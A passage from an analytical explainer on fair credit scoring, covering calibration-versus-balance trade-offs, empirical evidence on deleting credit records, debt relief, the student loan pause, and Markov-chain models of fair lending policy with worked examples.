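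An imprecise score can separate the repayment curves even though its random errors raise some people's scores and lower others'. The score is imperfect evidence, so what it implies about a person depends on the group they come from. Suppose that "steady" people repay with probability 90 percent and should get a high score, while "strained" people repay with probability 40 percent and should get a low one. In group J, 80 percent of people are steady, and in group K, 50 percent. With thick files, the score is right for 80 percent of people of each type. With thin files, it is right for only 60 percent.

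| | Repayment at a low score | Repayment at a high score | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group J, thick files | 65% | 87% | 80% |
| Group K, thick files | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Group K, thin files | 60% | 70% | 65% |

When both groups have thick files, the score has the same error rates in J and K, but K's curve is still lower. Half of J's low scorers are steady people with the wrong score, compared with a fifth of K's, because J has more steady people. Thin files in K flatten its curve, because a high score is then only weak evidence that someone is steady. K's curve falls further below J's at the high score and moves closer to it at the low score.

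Blattner and Nelson found the same flattening in their data for minority and low-income applicants. Their simulations showed that unbiased errors of this kind can produce the miscalibration that people often interpret as bias, if the groups' true default rates differ.

In the example, better files would steepen K's curve, so a lender could find more of K's steady members. But K's repayment rate would stay at 65 percent, because knowing more about people does not by itself make them more likely to repay. Blattner and Nelson estimated, using a model of mortgage lending, that equally precise scores would cut the differences in approval rates by up to half. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how risk and error are distributed, but it is hard to dispute that the differences would shrink. Without better files, the problem can perpetuate itself, because people whom lenders refuse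 have fewer chances to build up a file.

Thin files probably matter less outside the mortgage market. Bakker and colleagues found that black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average and white 30-year-olds had 11. They also note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper finds no miscalibration among mortgage applicants, unlike the 2021 version. Mortgage applicants are unusually creditworthy, so the curves could well be closer together for them than for the whole population. A policy maker should estimate the curve part using data from the market in question.

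### Loan terms that cause default

A repayment curve also reflects what lenders charge. On a five-year loan of $20,000, the monthly payment is about $406 at 8 percent interest and $465 at 14 percent. A borrower who can spare $430 a month will repay the loan at 8 percent but default at 14 percent. If members of group B get worse terms than members of group A with the same score, B's curve will be lower even if the two groups are equally able to pay.

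Groups can get different terms at the same score if loan officers use their discretion unfairly, or if the groups borrow from different lenders. Bakker and colleagues cite extensive research that finds racial gaps in lending, especially where loan officers have discretion. But they doubt that loan terms explain much of the repayment gap they measured, because young adults mostly fall behind on phone and utility bills, and those companies generally offer everyone the same terms. This argument is convincing for a measure that covers every bill in a credit file, but much weaker for a policy maker who wants to equalize repayment on a product such as car loans, where terms vary by borrower.

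Loan terms also complicate the 6.5-point estimate in the three-band example, which holds B's repayment curve fixed while B's scores rise. If higher scores brought cheaper loans and these prevented some defaults, B's curve would rise too, and less of the gap would remain. Rateike and colleagues also assume that the repayment curve doesn't change over time, which rules out this effect.

### What equal repayment rates would change about the score

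*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) contains the proof Horwich cites about the conflict between calibration and balance. The theorem applies to scores that are probabilities, here the probability of repaying, and involves three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires that in each group, 70 percent of the people with a score of 70 percent repay, and likewise for every other score. The other two are balance among people who repay and balance among people who default.

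A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal repayment rates. The proof is short. Let v be the average score of people who repay and u the average score of people who default. The balance conditions make u and v the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate. So for each group s:

[1 − Q(s)] u + Q(s) v = Q(s)

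Subtracting B's equation from A's gives:

[Q(A) − Q(B)] (v − u) = Q(A) − Q(B)

If the repayment rates differ, dividing both sides by the difference gives v − u = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, v must be 1 and u must be 0, so everyone who repays has a score of 1 and everyone who defaults has a score of 0. If the repayment rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many values of u and v satisfy them.

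Suppose the lender in the three-band example scores each person at the actual repayment rate for their group and band, which makes the scores perfectly calibrated. People who repay then have an average score of 82 percent in group A and 63 percent in group B, while people who default average 57 percent in A and 39 percent in B. To make these averages equal between the groups, the lender would have to misstate some people's chance of repaying.

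Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet the conditions only if the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. But even when the conditions hold to within 1 percent, their formula permits a gap of about 10 percentage points in repayment rates. The theorem therefore rules out meeting the conditions exactly more firmly than it rules out a tolerable compromise.

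Meeting the equal-repayment target would remove this obstacle but would not guarantee a useful score that meets all three conditions. The only score certain to meet them gives everyone the common repayment rate, so a lender can't use it to tell good risks from bad ones.

Suppose groups M and N both have a repayment rate of 70 percent. Everyone in M has the same chance of repaying, so a calibrated score must be 70 percent for all of them. In N, any calibrated score that distinguishes the low band from the high band gives the people who repay an average above 70 percent. A calibrated score can therefore achieve balance only by ignoring the difference between N's two bands and giving everyone 70 percent.

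Kleinberg and colleagues show that for some other pairs of groups with equal repayment rates, an informative score can meet all three conditions. This is possible if one informative calibrated score favors the first group, or neither, and another favors the second group, or neither. Assigning people at random to one score or the other, in the right proportions, balances the advantages. But two people with identical files could then get different scores. If the policy maker forbids that, deciding whether a suitable score exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

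Equal scores would not remove the conflict in the same way. A calibrated score averages to the group's repayment rate, so if repayment rates differ, the average scores must differ too. A policy maker who equalizes scores while repayment stays unequal therefore gets a miscalibrated score. In the three-band example, a middle-band score would still mean a 70 percent chance of repaying in group A and 60 percent in group B. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a decision maker who knows this has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. A lender that required a 65 percent chance of repaying would want to approve the middle band in group A and refuse it in group B.

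## Ways of equalising scores and what they do to repayment

A policy maker can narrow the score gap by changing the scores themselves, the credit files behind them, or the circumstances of the people in those files. Whether this also narrows the repayment gap depends on whether a credit score affects repayment or only predicts it.

A credit score clearly reflects repayment behaviour, since people who start paying on time eventually get higher scores, but it is much less clear that a higher score makes anyone pay on time. If it doesn't, raising a group's scores leaves its overall repayment rate unchanged, so its repayment curve, which shows the repayment rate at each score, must fall just enough to offset the higher scores.

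A score could still affect repayment through lenders. A higher score may get a borrower a cheaper loan, which can prevent default, or a bigger loan than they can afford, which can cause it. Debt collectors also have leverage because some people pay to avoid bad marks in their credit files, so deleting the marks could reduce repayment. The best evidence on these effects comes from events that changed people's scores without changing their finances.

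### Rewriting scores by group

The most direct way to meet the equal-score target is to replace the scores. In quantile matching, each member of group B gets the score of the person at the same percentile in group A, so B's median member gets A's median score. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) proposes a related method that moves all groups to a distribution between their original ones.

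The table applies quantile matching to the three-band example.

| | Low band | Middle band | High band | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's shares before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Group B's repayment before | 30% | 60% | 92% | 51.4% |
| Group B's shares after | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Group B's repayment after | 30% | 30% | 72.8% | 51.4% |
| Group A's shares, before and after | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
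| Group A's repayment, before and after | 40% | 70% | 95% | 76.5% |

Everyone in B's new middle band comes from its old low band, so 30 percent of them repay. The new high band combines B's old middle and high bands, and 72.8 percent of its members repay. The score gap is now zero, but the repayment gap is still 25.1 percentage points. Different scores accounted for 18.6 of those points before the change, whereas different repayment curves now account for all 25.1.

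Rewriting changes only people's labels, so it does not raise B's repayment rate to 70 percent, the rate in the earlier calculation with A's scores.

Rewriting scores can widen access to loans if lenders have to treat equal scores equally. Suppose the groups are the same size and a lender requires an 80 percent chance of repaying. Before the change, it approves the high band, which is half of A and a fifth of B. Afterwards, the high band contains half of each group and 83.9 percent of the people in it repay, so the lender approves them all. But a lender that requires 90 percent would approve the high band before the change and nobody afterwards. The fifth of B with a 92 percent chance of repaying would lose their loans because the new scores put them in the same band as riskier people.

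Other methods lose less information. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) used it in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* to find the most accurate predictions that have the same distribution in every group. For two groups of equal size, the method averages the groups' scores at each rank. If the bands have scores of 580, 660 and 740, both groups end up with 20 percent at 580, 30 percent at 620, 30 percent at 700 and 20 percent at 740.

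Group B's best payers keep their score of 740, and the people who repay 60 percent of the time get 700, so a lender can still tell them apart. But 60 percent of group A lose 40 points. The groups' repayment rates are still 76.5 and 51.4 percent, and the new scores could affect repayment only through how lenders use them.

### Removing bankruptcies and defaults from files

A government can order credit bureaus to delete some of the records used to calculate scores, instead of changing the scores themselves. In the United States, a bankruptcy "flag" stays in a person's credit file for seven years if the person completed a repayment plan under Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code, and for ten years under Chapter 7, which cancels debts in exchange for assets. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups around seven years, when only the Chapter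 13 filers lose their flags.

When the flag disappeared, scores rose by about 9 points from an average of 594. The effect shrank to about 2 points by the third year, but borrowing kept growing. After three years, credit card limits were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, an increase of almost half, and card balances were $781 higher. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year.

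The higher scores implied a default risk about 3 percentage points lower, although the flag had disappeared because a set date had passed. The deleted information still helped predict missed payments. Among people with the same earlier credit score, those with a recently deleted flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people who had never filed for bankruptcy, 19.3 percent of whom fell behind. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points, and the rate among people who had never filed was 11.7 percent.

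Deleting the flags therefore moved riskier people to higher scores, which lowers the repayment rate at those scores. It did not help them repay by raising their earnings, since the researchers could rule out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points. They had no data on interest rates, so they could not test whether cheaper loans prevented some defaults.

Chile tried deletion on a much larger scale in February 2012, when a law made credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. This cleared the records of 2.8 million people, 21 percent of adults. Banks could still see defaults at other banks, but they could no longer see unpaid store cards and utility bills.

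Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, estimated how the deletion changed banks' predictions. They trained statistical models with and without the deleted records and compared each borrower's predicted risk of default. Without the records, predicted risk fell for 95 percent of people who had defaulted and rose for 89 percent of people who had not, because a bank that can't tell the two groups apart has to judge both by their average risk.

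People whose predicted risk fell substantially borrowed 11.8 percent more, and people whose predicted risk rose substantially borrowed 6.4 percent less. The second group was more than three times as large, so total borrowing across the two fell by 3.5 percent. The estimate assumes that, without the law, borrowing in these groups would have followed the same trend as among people whose predicted risk barely changed. This is reasonable because the trends had been similar before the law.

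The median interest rate on small consumer loans also rose, from 26 percent before the deletion to almost 35 percent by the fourth quarter after it, while rates on large loans did not change. This is only a comparison over time, so it is weaker evidence than the borrowing results, but it is what one would expect if lenders could no longer identify the safest small borrowers.

The people whose predicted risk rose most were poorer than average and resembled the people who gained most, except that they had not defaulted. This is the most worrying result for a policy maker who wants to help a disadvantaged group. If many people in the group have defaulted, deletion may raise the group's average score while lowering the scores of members who have always repaid. Liberman and colleagues also simulated removing gender from lenders' data and found that predicted risk would rise disproportionately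 for women.

A similar pattern appeared in the United States in 2017, when credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, card limits rose by 6 percent for people who lost a record, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a record, credit moved away from those in parts of the market where such records were common.

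The benefit to scores may also be temporary, because a one-off deletion does not change the process that produces defaults. Chile's law cleared old defaults but let credit bureaus report new ones. Within three years, the number of people with a reported default was almost back to its old level and still rising.

### Deleting or forgiving medical debt

Deleting records that predict little does less harm, but it may also do little good. In April 2023, the three national US credit bureaus finished deleting medical debts under $500 that had gone to debt collectors. In *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) compared people whose debts had been just below the cutoff with people just above it. The number of medical debts in their files fell by 61 percent, but the researchers found no effect on credit scores, credit limits or repayment,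 even two years later. They ruled out an average score increase of more than 5.5 points.

Their explanation is that medical debt adds almost nothing to a prediction based on the rest of a credit file. The models they trained to predict default performed nearly identically with and without it. Medical debt could still add noise to the predictions for people with short credit histories, especially those with low incomes, so deleting it may make scores slightly more precise for those people without closing much of the gap between groups.

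*Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a much larger figure: scores rose by an average of 25 points after removals between 2012 and 2020. But other bad records may disappear from a file around the same time as a medical debt, and a comparison of scores before and after would then count both effects. The $500 cutoff gives a cleaner test of the 2023 deletion. Scoring formulas have also changed, and VantageScore stopped using medical debt altogether in January 2023.

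Canceling the debt itself has little more effect. *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) reports on experiments in which a charity bought and forgave $169 million of medical debt for 83,401 randomly chosen people. Where collectors would otherwise have reported the debt to credit bureaus, forgiving it raised scores by 3.4 points and eventually raised credit limits by $340. Among these people, those with no other debts in collection gained 13.8 points. Where collectors would not have reported the debt, forgiving it had no average effect on outcomes in people's credit files.

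The 3.4-point gain is small enough to be consistent with Duarte and colleagues' results. Relief also reduced repayment. In the part of the trial that tracked other medical bills, 16.2 percent of people who got no relief had another unpaid bill sent to a collector. Relief raised this share by 1.1 percentage points, mostly because people paid less on bills they already had. Kluender and colleagues suggest that some people expected more relief or misunderstood how much of their debt was gone.

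### The student loan payment pause

The US government's pandemic pause on federal student loan payments was a much larger, unplanned test. The pause lasted from March 2020 to September 2023, and for another year lenders did not report missed payments to credit bureaus. Fox 7 Austin's *Here's how the student loan payment pause impacted borrowers' credit scores* describes a New York Fed study, which found that scores rose for 79 percent of federal borrowers, or 30 million people. About 8 million moved into a higher score group.

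The student loan payment pause helped a group that had started with lower credit scores. Among people aged 25 to 40, student loan holders had scores about 30 points lower than other people at the start of the pandemic, according to the Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers Credit Access*. The NBER's *Evaluating the Effect of Deferred Student Loan Repayments* reports that borrowers who had missed payments in the past gained most. A policy maker aiming for equal scores would have seen progress.

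The pause also gave the average eligible borrower an extra $138 a month, but borrowers mostly did not use it to catch up on other debts. Dinerstein, Yannelis and Chen (2024), in *Debt Moratoria*, compared borrowers whose loans the government owned, and therefore froze, with borrowers whose loans it did not own. Those with frozen loans took on more mortgage, car and credit card debt instead of avoiding missed payments. The NBER puts the increase at $1,800 by the end of 2022. The increase came mainly from people with no missed payments, whose scores had not changed, so the extra cash probably explains it better than higher scores do.

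Missed student loan payments returned to credit files in early 2025. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) shows how far scores fell for borrowers who were newly 90 days behind:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 points |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 points |
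| 720 or higher | 0.4 million | −177 points |

In the first quarter of 2020, 14.4 percent of student loan borrowers were at least 90 days behind or in default. After about five years of relief and higher scores, the share was almost the same, at 13.7 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

The economy and the borrowers had both changed, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the 3.6 million people who had recently defaulted were behind on their student loans in 2019, while nearly half had no student loan or no payment due then. But if higher scores did much to improve repayment, one would expect some sign of it here. Instead, many of the new defaulters were in trouble on their other debts too, and 56 percent of those with a credit card were behind on one.

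### Building a credit record with small loans

Credit-builder loans are meant to add good information to a credit file rather than remove bad information. The lender keeps the money in a locked account while the borrower makes monthly payments, then hands it over, so the lender takes little risk. The lender also reports each payment to the credit bureaus, which lets someone without a credit history build one.

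Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested credit-builder loans in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, a randomized trial with about 1,500 members of a credit union. On average, the loans had no effect on scores. Scores tended to rise for people who had no other loans and fall for people who did. Some of the people with other loans missed payments on them after taking on another monthly bill. Offering credit-builder loans to a whole disadvantaged group could therefore harm some of its members.

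The loans also address a fairly small part of the score gap. Bakker and colleagues tested how much of the gap between black and white Americans would remain if particular features of their credit files matched. Matching the age and type of people's first accounts made almost no difference. Whether people had ever been authorized users on someone else's credit card, often a parent's, explained at most 12 percent of the gap. Late payments explained another 65 percent.

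Credit-builder loans could still help lenders find good borrowers who have thin files. But better files can make a score more informative without raising the group's repayment rate, as in the earlier example of group K.

### Cash, income and wealth

If most of the score gap comes from missed payments, an obvious remedy is to give people more money to pay their bills. The unpaid bills are often small. Bakker and colleagues found an average balance of about $984 among people whose utility, phone or similar bills had gone to a collector.

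A large trial suggests that cash alone does not solve the problem. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years. Bakker and colleagues report that the payments did not significantly affect delinquencies. The trial could have missed a modest effect, and a permanent income might work differently from a temporary one, but the $36,000 each person received was many times the typical unpaid bill.

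The result fits broader evidence that income explains only part of the repayment gaps. In the data from Bakker and colleagues, people who ranked 10 percentiles higher by income were 3.5 percentage points less likely to fall behind. The income ranks of black and white young adults were about 16 percentiles apart, which would account for only 5.5 points of the 37-point repayment gap. Even the more detailed measures of income and wealth described earlier explained at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps by race, parental income and hometown.

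Even that may overstate the effect of money. People's income in 2020 predicted whether they had fallen behind on payments in 2004–2008 better than their income in any year up to 2010 did, although they could not have used their 2020 income to make those payments. Some people may have borrowed or fallen behind with their future earnings in mind, but it seems more likely that income is partly a sign of something else that also affects repayment.

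In a survey of 754 young adults, differences in unexpected costs accounted for less than 24 percent of the gaps between groups. But Black respondents gave money to friends and relatives more often, and accounting for this noticeably reduced the repayment gap. How often people were asked for money mattered more than how much they gave, so the requests may partly reflect having friends and relatives who are also short of money.

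### Childhood and the repayment gap

In the same data, parents' credit scores explain more than income does, accounting for 37 percent of the repayment gap between black and white people and 47 percent of the gap between people from richer and poorer families. This suggests looking for causes in childhood, though it does not show that parents' scores cause the gaps.

In the study of children who moved between counties, mentioned earlier, Bakker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a place from the kinds of families who live there. They took people whose families had moved exactly once and measured each county's usual repayment rate using other people with similar parental income and the same birth year. If places had no effect and only attracted different families, a child's age when they moved should not matter.

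Each extra year of childhood in a county where the repayment rate was 1 percentage point higher raised a child's own chance of repaying as an adult by about 0.02 percentage points. The benefit was the same for all moves before birth, shrank steadily with the child's age at the move, and stopped changing at around age 25. Over a whole childhood, it added up to 52 percent of the difference in repayment rates between the two counties.

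For example, among white people from lower-income families, about 64 percent of those who grew up in Indianapolis fell behind, compared with 33 percent in Brooklyn. If the average effect applied to this pair, a child who moved from Indianapolis to Brooklyn at birth would be about 16 percentage points less likely to fall behind, and a child who moved at age 10 would be about 10 points less likely.

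The method requires that families who moved to high-repayment places when their children were young did not differ in other relevant ways from families who made similar moves later. It does not require families to choose their destinations at random. Comparing siblings helps because they share a family but were different ages when it moved, and this comparison gave nearly the same estimate, 50 percent. It cannot rule out every other difference between siblings, though. If a promotion led a family to move, for example, the younger child would also spend more childhood years with a better-paid parent.

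Higher adult incomes explained only about a tenth of the effect. Children who grew up where people often fell behind on car loans were more likely to do so themselves, even after accounting for local repayment of credit cards and student loans. Bakker and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that children learn ways of handling money from the people around them.

The estimate of over half applies to differences between hometowns, not to the whole racial gap. Some evidence suggests that childhood affects that gap too. White people from Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and DuPage County, Illinois, repay at similar rates, but black people from Norfolk have a repayment rate 32 points higher than those from DuPage. Among children who moved, the repayment rate of their own race in the new county had a weight of 0.42 in predicting their later repayment, and the rate of the other race had a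 weight of 0.10. These weights imply that if black and white children spent their whole childhoods in a county with a 10-point smaller racial gap, the gap between them would shrink by about 3 points.

It is still unclear how policy makers could use these results. Repayment is higher in counties where poorer children have more friends from better-off families, but that is only a correlation. Not every family can move to a high-repayment county, and the county might change if many did. Bakker and colleagues recommend programs for children and young adults, such as financial coaching. Such programs are reasonable to consider, but the study does not test whether any of them could reproduce the effect of growing up somewhere else.

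### Which interventions move scores, repayment or both

| Intervention | Score distribution | Repayment curve | Group's repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting scores by group | Equal by design | Falls where scores were raised | No direct change |
| Deleting bankruptcies or defaults | Rises for people with those records, often temporarily | Falls where riskier people move up | No demonstrated gain |
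| Deleting small medical debts | No detectable change | Little change expected | No detectable change |
| Pausing student loan payments | Rose, then fell sharply for people who missed payments | Unreliable while files omitted missed payments | Little lasting change |
| Credit-builder loans | No average change | May become steeper for thin files | No demonstrated gain |
| Cash for three years | Little change expected | Little change expected | No significant change |
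| Growing up where more people repay | Rises | Probably rises | Rises |

The last row is the only one with good evidence of higher repayment. The effect on scores is also plausible, because people who miss fewer payments build better credit records. The Moving to Opportunity experiment helped poor families move to better-off neighborhoods, and a study cited by Bakker and colleagues found that the children later had higher credit scores. The curve probably rises as well, since people from high-repayment counties repay more often than others with the same score.

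A credit score seems mainly to predict repayment and to have at most a weak effect on it. The evidence is weakest on loan prices, because neither the bankruptcy study nor the Chilean study had data on the interest rate each borrower paid. A policy maker who believes that cheaper loans would prevent defaults could test this by lowering rates for randomly chosen borrowers, without changing anyone's score. Childhood programs would take much longer to evaluate, since a child born this year will not turn 30 until 2056.

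## Writing each target into a lending policy

Lending decisions change people's credit scores, which tend to rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default. A policy maker can therefore look for approval rates that bring two groups to a target and keep them there. Rateike and colleagues turned this search into an optimization problem that requires each group's repayment curve and transition rule.

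### From approval rates to next period's scores

Take a person in group s with score x. The lender approves them with probability π(x,s), and if they get a loan they repay it with probability ℓ(x,s). The transition rule g then gives the chance that they end up at score k. Adding up the three possible routes gives the transition probability:

P(k|x,s) = π(x,s) ℓ(x,s) g(k|x, repaid, s) + π(x,s) [1 − ℓ(x,s)] g(k|x, defaulted, s) + [1 − π(x,s)] g(k|x, refused, s)

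(The original formula also lets a refused person's next score depend on whether they would have repaid.)

Consider a small example with two score bands. In group A, 60 percent of low scorers and 90 percent of high scorers would repay a loan. In group B, the figures are 50 and 85 percent. The lender always approves high scorers. A high scorer who defaults drops to the low band, a low scorer who gets a loan and repays it has a 50 percent chance of rising to the high band, and everyone else stays in the same band.

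If the lender approves every low scorer too, a low scorer in group A has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent chance of rising to a high score, and a high scorer has a 10 percent chance of falling to a low one. In group B, the chances are 25 and 15 percent.

To get a group's next score distribution, multiply the share at each score by the transition probabilities and add up:

μₜ₊₁(k|s) = Σₓ μₜ(x|s) P(k|x,s)

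This makes the scores a Markov chain, in which a person's next score depends only on their current score. Real scores fit this only roughly. If two people both score 600 and one has a bankruptcy flag about to be removed after seven years, that person's score is much more likely to rise. Rateike and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable if the score captures all the relevant history, but a lender can't tell from a score when an old record will disappear.

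### The long-run distribution and how to reach it

The long-run distribution is the one that the transition probabilities leave unchanged:

μ(k|s) = Σₓ μ(x|s) P(k|x,s)

With two bands, the share of a group in each band stays constant when as many people rise as fall. If h is the share of group A in the high band, then 0.3 × (1 − h) = 0.1 × h, where 0.3 is the fraction of the low band that rises and 0.1 is the fraction of the high band that falls. Solving this gives an h of 75 percent. For group B, the share in the high band is 62.5 percent. At these shares, the repayment rates are 82.5 percent for A and 71.9 percent for B.

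A standard theorem guarantees that a group will reach a single long-run distribution from any start if its chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that a person at any score can eventually reach any other. This condition would fail if the lender in the example refused everyone, because nobody's score would ever change and the long-run distribution would be the starting one. Aperiodic means that returns to a score aren't restricted to fixed intervals. This condition would fail if everyone swapped bands every period, and the shares could then alternate forever.

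These conditions are sufficient for the chain to settle, but not necessary. If the lender refused all low scorers, nobody could leave the low band, so the chain would not be irreducible. It would still settle with everyone in the low band, regardless of where they started.

To check both conditions at once, Rateike and colleagues put the transition probabilities in a matrix with one row and one column per score band. With n bands, they require every entry of the matrix's nth power to be positive, so that a person can get from any band to any other in exactly n periods. With three or more bands, this test is sufficient but not necessary, although they call it both. Suppose everyone in band 1 moves to band 2, everyone in band 2 moves to band 3, and people in band 3 split between bands 1 and 2. This chain meets both conditions, but nobody who starts in band 1 can be in band 3 exactly three periods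 later. Using the power n² − 2n + 2, which is 10 for four bands, makes the test both necessary and sufficient. The error does not affect their simulations, where every transition has a positive probability.

### The objective and the constraints

The policy maker also has to choose what the policy should maximize. The main example uses the lender's long-run profit:

U(π) = Σₓ,ₛ γ(s) μ(x|s) π(x,s) [ℓ(x,s) − c]

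Here γ(s) is the group's share of the population and c is the cost of a loan. If c is 0.8, the lender gains 0.2 when a borrower repays and loses 0.8 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80 percent.

The problem is then to find the approval probabilities that maximize profit, subject to the convergence conditions and a fairness constraint. The fairness constraint limits the long-run gap between groups, in either scores or repayment, to the tolerance ε. Because this limit applies only in the long run, a policy that satisfies it may miss the target for many periods before reaching it.

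The objective can also be something other than profit, such as the average repayment rate or the average score. Another option is to minimize the default rate of the group that defaults most, which never rewards making the better-off group worse off. Two of the printed formulas for these options need correcting before use. The formula for the average score leaves out the score, so it has the same value under every policy. The formula for the highest default rate has its sign reversed, so minimizing it would make that rate as high as possible.

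A policy can also require that approval rates never fall as scores rise. Rateike and colleagues present this rule mainly as a way to make decisions predictable, but it also stops a lender from meeting the equal-score target by turning away a group's best borrowers. In the two-band example, a refusal leaves a score unchanged, so a lender can protect B's high scores by refusing high scorers. If it approved all of B's low scorers but only 56 percent of its high scorers, fewer high scorers would default and 75 percent of B would end up in the high band, the same as A. With the rule in place, B's high share can't exceed 62.5 percent.

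### Meeting each target with two bands

If the lender continues to approve all high scorers and all of B, it only has to set the approval rate for A's low scorers.

| | High-score share, A | High-score share, B | Repayment rate, A | Repayment rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 75% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 71.9% |
| Equal scores: approve 56% of A's low scorers | 62.5% | 62.5% | 78.8% | 71.9% |
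| Equal repayment: approve 22% of A's low scorers | 39.6% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Approve everyone, and B repays at A's rates | 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

To equalize scores, the lender approves only 56 percent of A's low scorers. Fewer of them get the chance to raise their scores, so the share of A with high scores falls to B's level. A repayment gap of 6.9 percentage points remains because B still repays less often in each score band.

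Equal repayment requires a much harsher policy than equal scores. A has to have worse scores than B to offset its better repayment curve, so the lender approves only 22 percent of A's low scorers. It ends up approving 53 percent of A and everyone in B. Both policies lower A's outcomes without improving B's, and whether that is acceptable is a separate question. Allowing a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups raises the approval rate for A's low scorers to 69 percent under the equal-score target and 43 percent under the equal-repayment target.

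Both policies also involve chance, since two of A's low scorers can get different decisions even though the lender sees no difference between them. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) proved more generally in *Fairness with Dynamics* that the best policy may have to be random under a fairness constraint, whereas without one, at least one best policy gives the same decision to everyone in the same position.

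Both gaps close only in the last row of the table, where B's repayment curve changes instead of the lending policy. Improving B's curve in just one band would also help. Raising repayment among B's high scorers from 85 to 90 percent would raise the group's overall rate to 78.6 percent. Raising repayment among its low scorers from 50 to 60 percent, an improvement twice as large, would raise the overall rate to only 76.7 percent. The high band has more effect because most of B is in it and because fewer defaults there let people keep their high scores.

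### Making the problem linear

In a linear problem, the objective and every constraint are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Such problems are easy to solve reliably, even when they are large. Rateike and colleagues describe theirs as linear when there is a limited number of score bands. The transition probabilities are indeed linear in the approval rates, but the targets depend on the long-run distribution, which is not. If p is the approval rate for A's low scorers, A's high share is:

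h = 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.1)

Raising p from zero to 50 percent increases the high share from zero to 60 percent, but raising it from 50 to 100 percent adds only 15 percentage points.

The policies that meet the equal-repayment target form a curved set, which makes them harder to search. For example, the target holds exactly if the lender approves 22 percent of A's low scorers and all of B's, or none of A's and 24 percent of B's. If the constraints were linear, a policy halfway between these two would also meet the target. Instead, the halfway policy leaves a small repayment gap of 0.4 points.

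The solution is to change the unknowns. Let ρ(x,1|s) be the long-run share of group s that has score x and gets a loan, and ρ(x,0|s) the share that has score x and gets refused. The score distribution is then a simple sum:

μ(x|s) = ρ(x,1|s) + ρ(x,0|s)

Everything the policy maker needs is linear in these joint frequencies:

- **Stable scores:** μ(k|s) = Σₓ [ρ(x,1|s) P₁(k|x,s) + ρ(x,0|s) P₀(k|x,s)] at every score k, where P₁ and P₀ are the transition probabilities after an approval and a refusal.
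- **Valid shares:** every ρ is at least zero, and each group's shares add up to 1.
- **Equal scores:** −ε ≤ μ(x|A) − μ(x|B) ≤ ε at every score x.
- **Equal repayment:** −ε ≤ Σₓ ℓ(x,A) μ(x|A) − Σₓ ℓ(x,B) μ(x|B) ≤ ε.
- **Profit:** U = Σₓ,ₛ γ(s) ρ(x,1|s) [ℓ(x,s) − c].

After solving for ρ, the policy maker recovers the approval rate at each score by dividing:

π(x,s) = ρ(x,1|s) / μ(x|s)

In the two-band example, stable scores in group A require 0.3 × ρ(low,1|A) = 0.1 × μ(high|A), where ρ(low,1|A) is the share of the group who are low scorers with loans and μ(high|A) is the share who are high scorers. The equal-score target sets the high scorers' share at 62.5 percent, so low scorers with loans must make up 20.8 percent of the group. Low scorers make up 37.5 percent of the group in total, so their approval rate is 20.8 / 37.5, or about 56 percent.

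Wen and colleagues used this method for a similar loan model in which later periods count for less than earlier ones. They proved that it finds the best fair policy whenever a fair policy exists. The convergence conditions don't fit the linear form, but the policy maker can check them after the solver finds a policy.

Some common requirements stay nonlinear even after the change. Under equal opportunity, each group's approval rate among people who would repay is one sum of joint frequencies divided by another, and the difference between two such ratios isn't linear. Rateike and colleagues used this constraint in their main simulations, so the problem they solved was nonlinear both before and after the change.

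A rule that ignores group membership causes the same difficulty, because it requires the ratio π(x,s) to be equal for both groups at every score. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) includes a constraint of this form, which stops the policy from depending on an outcome it should not use. In the two-band example, a lender that approves low scorers at the same rate in both groups cannot reduce the repayment gap below 10 points. It can equalize scores only by refusing all low scorers, and eventually everyone falls into the low band and is refused a loan.

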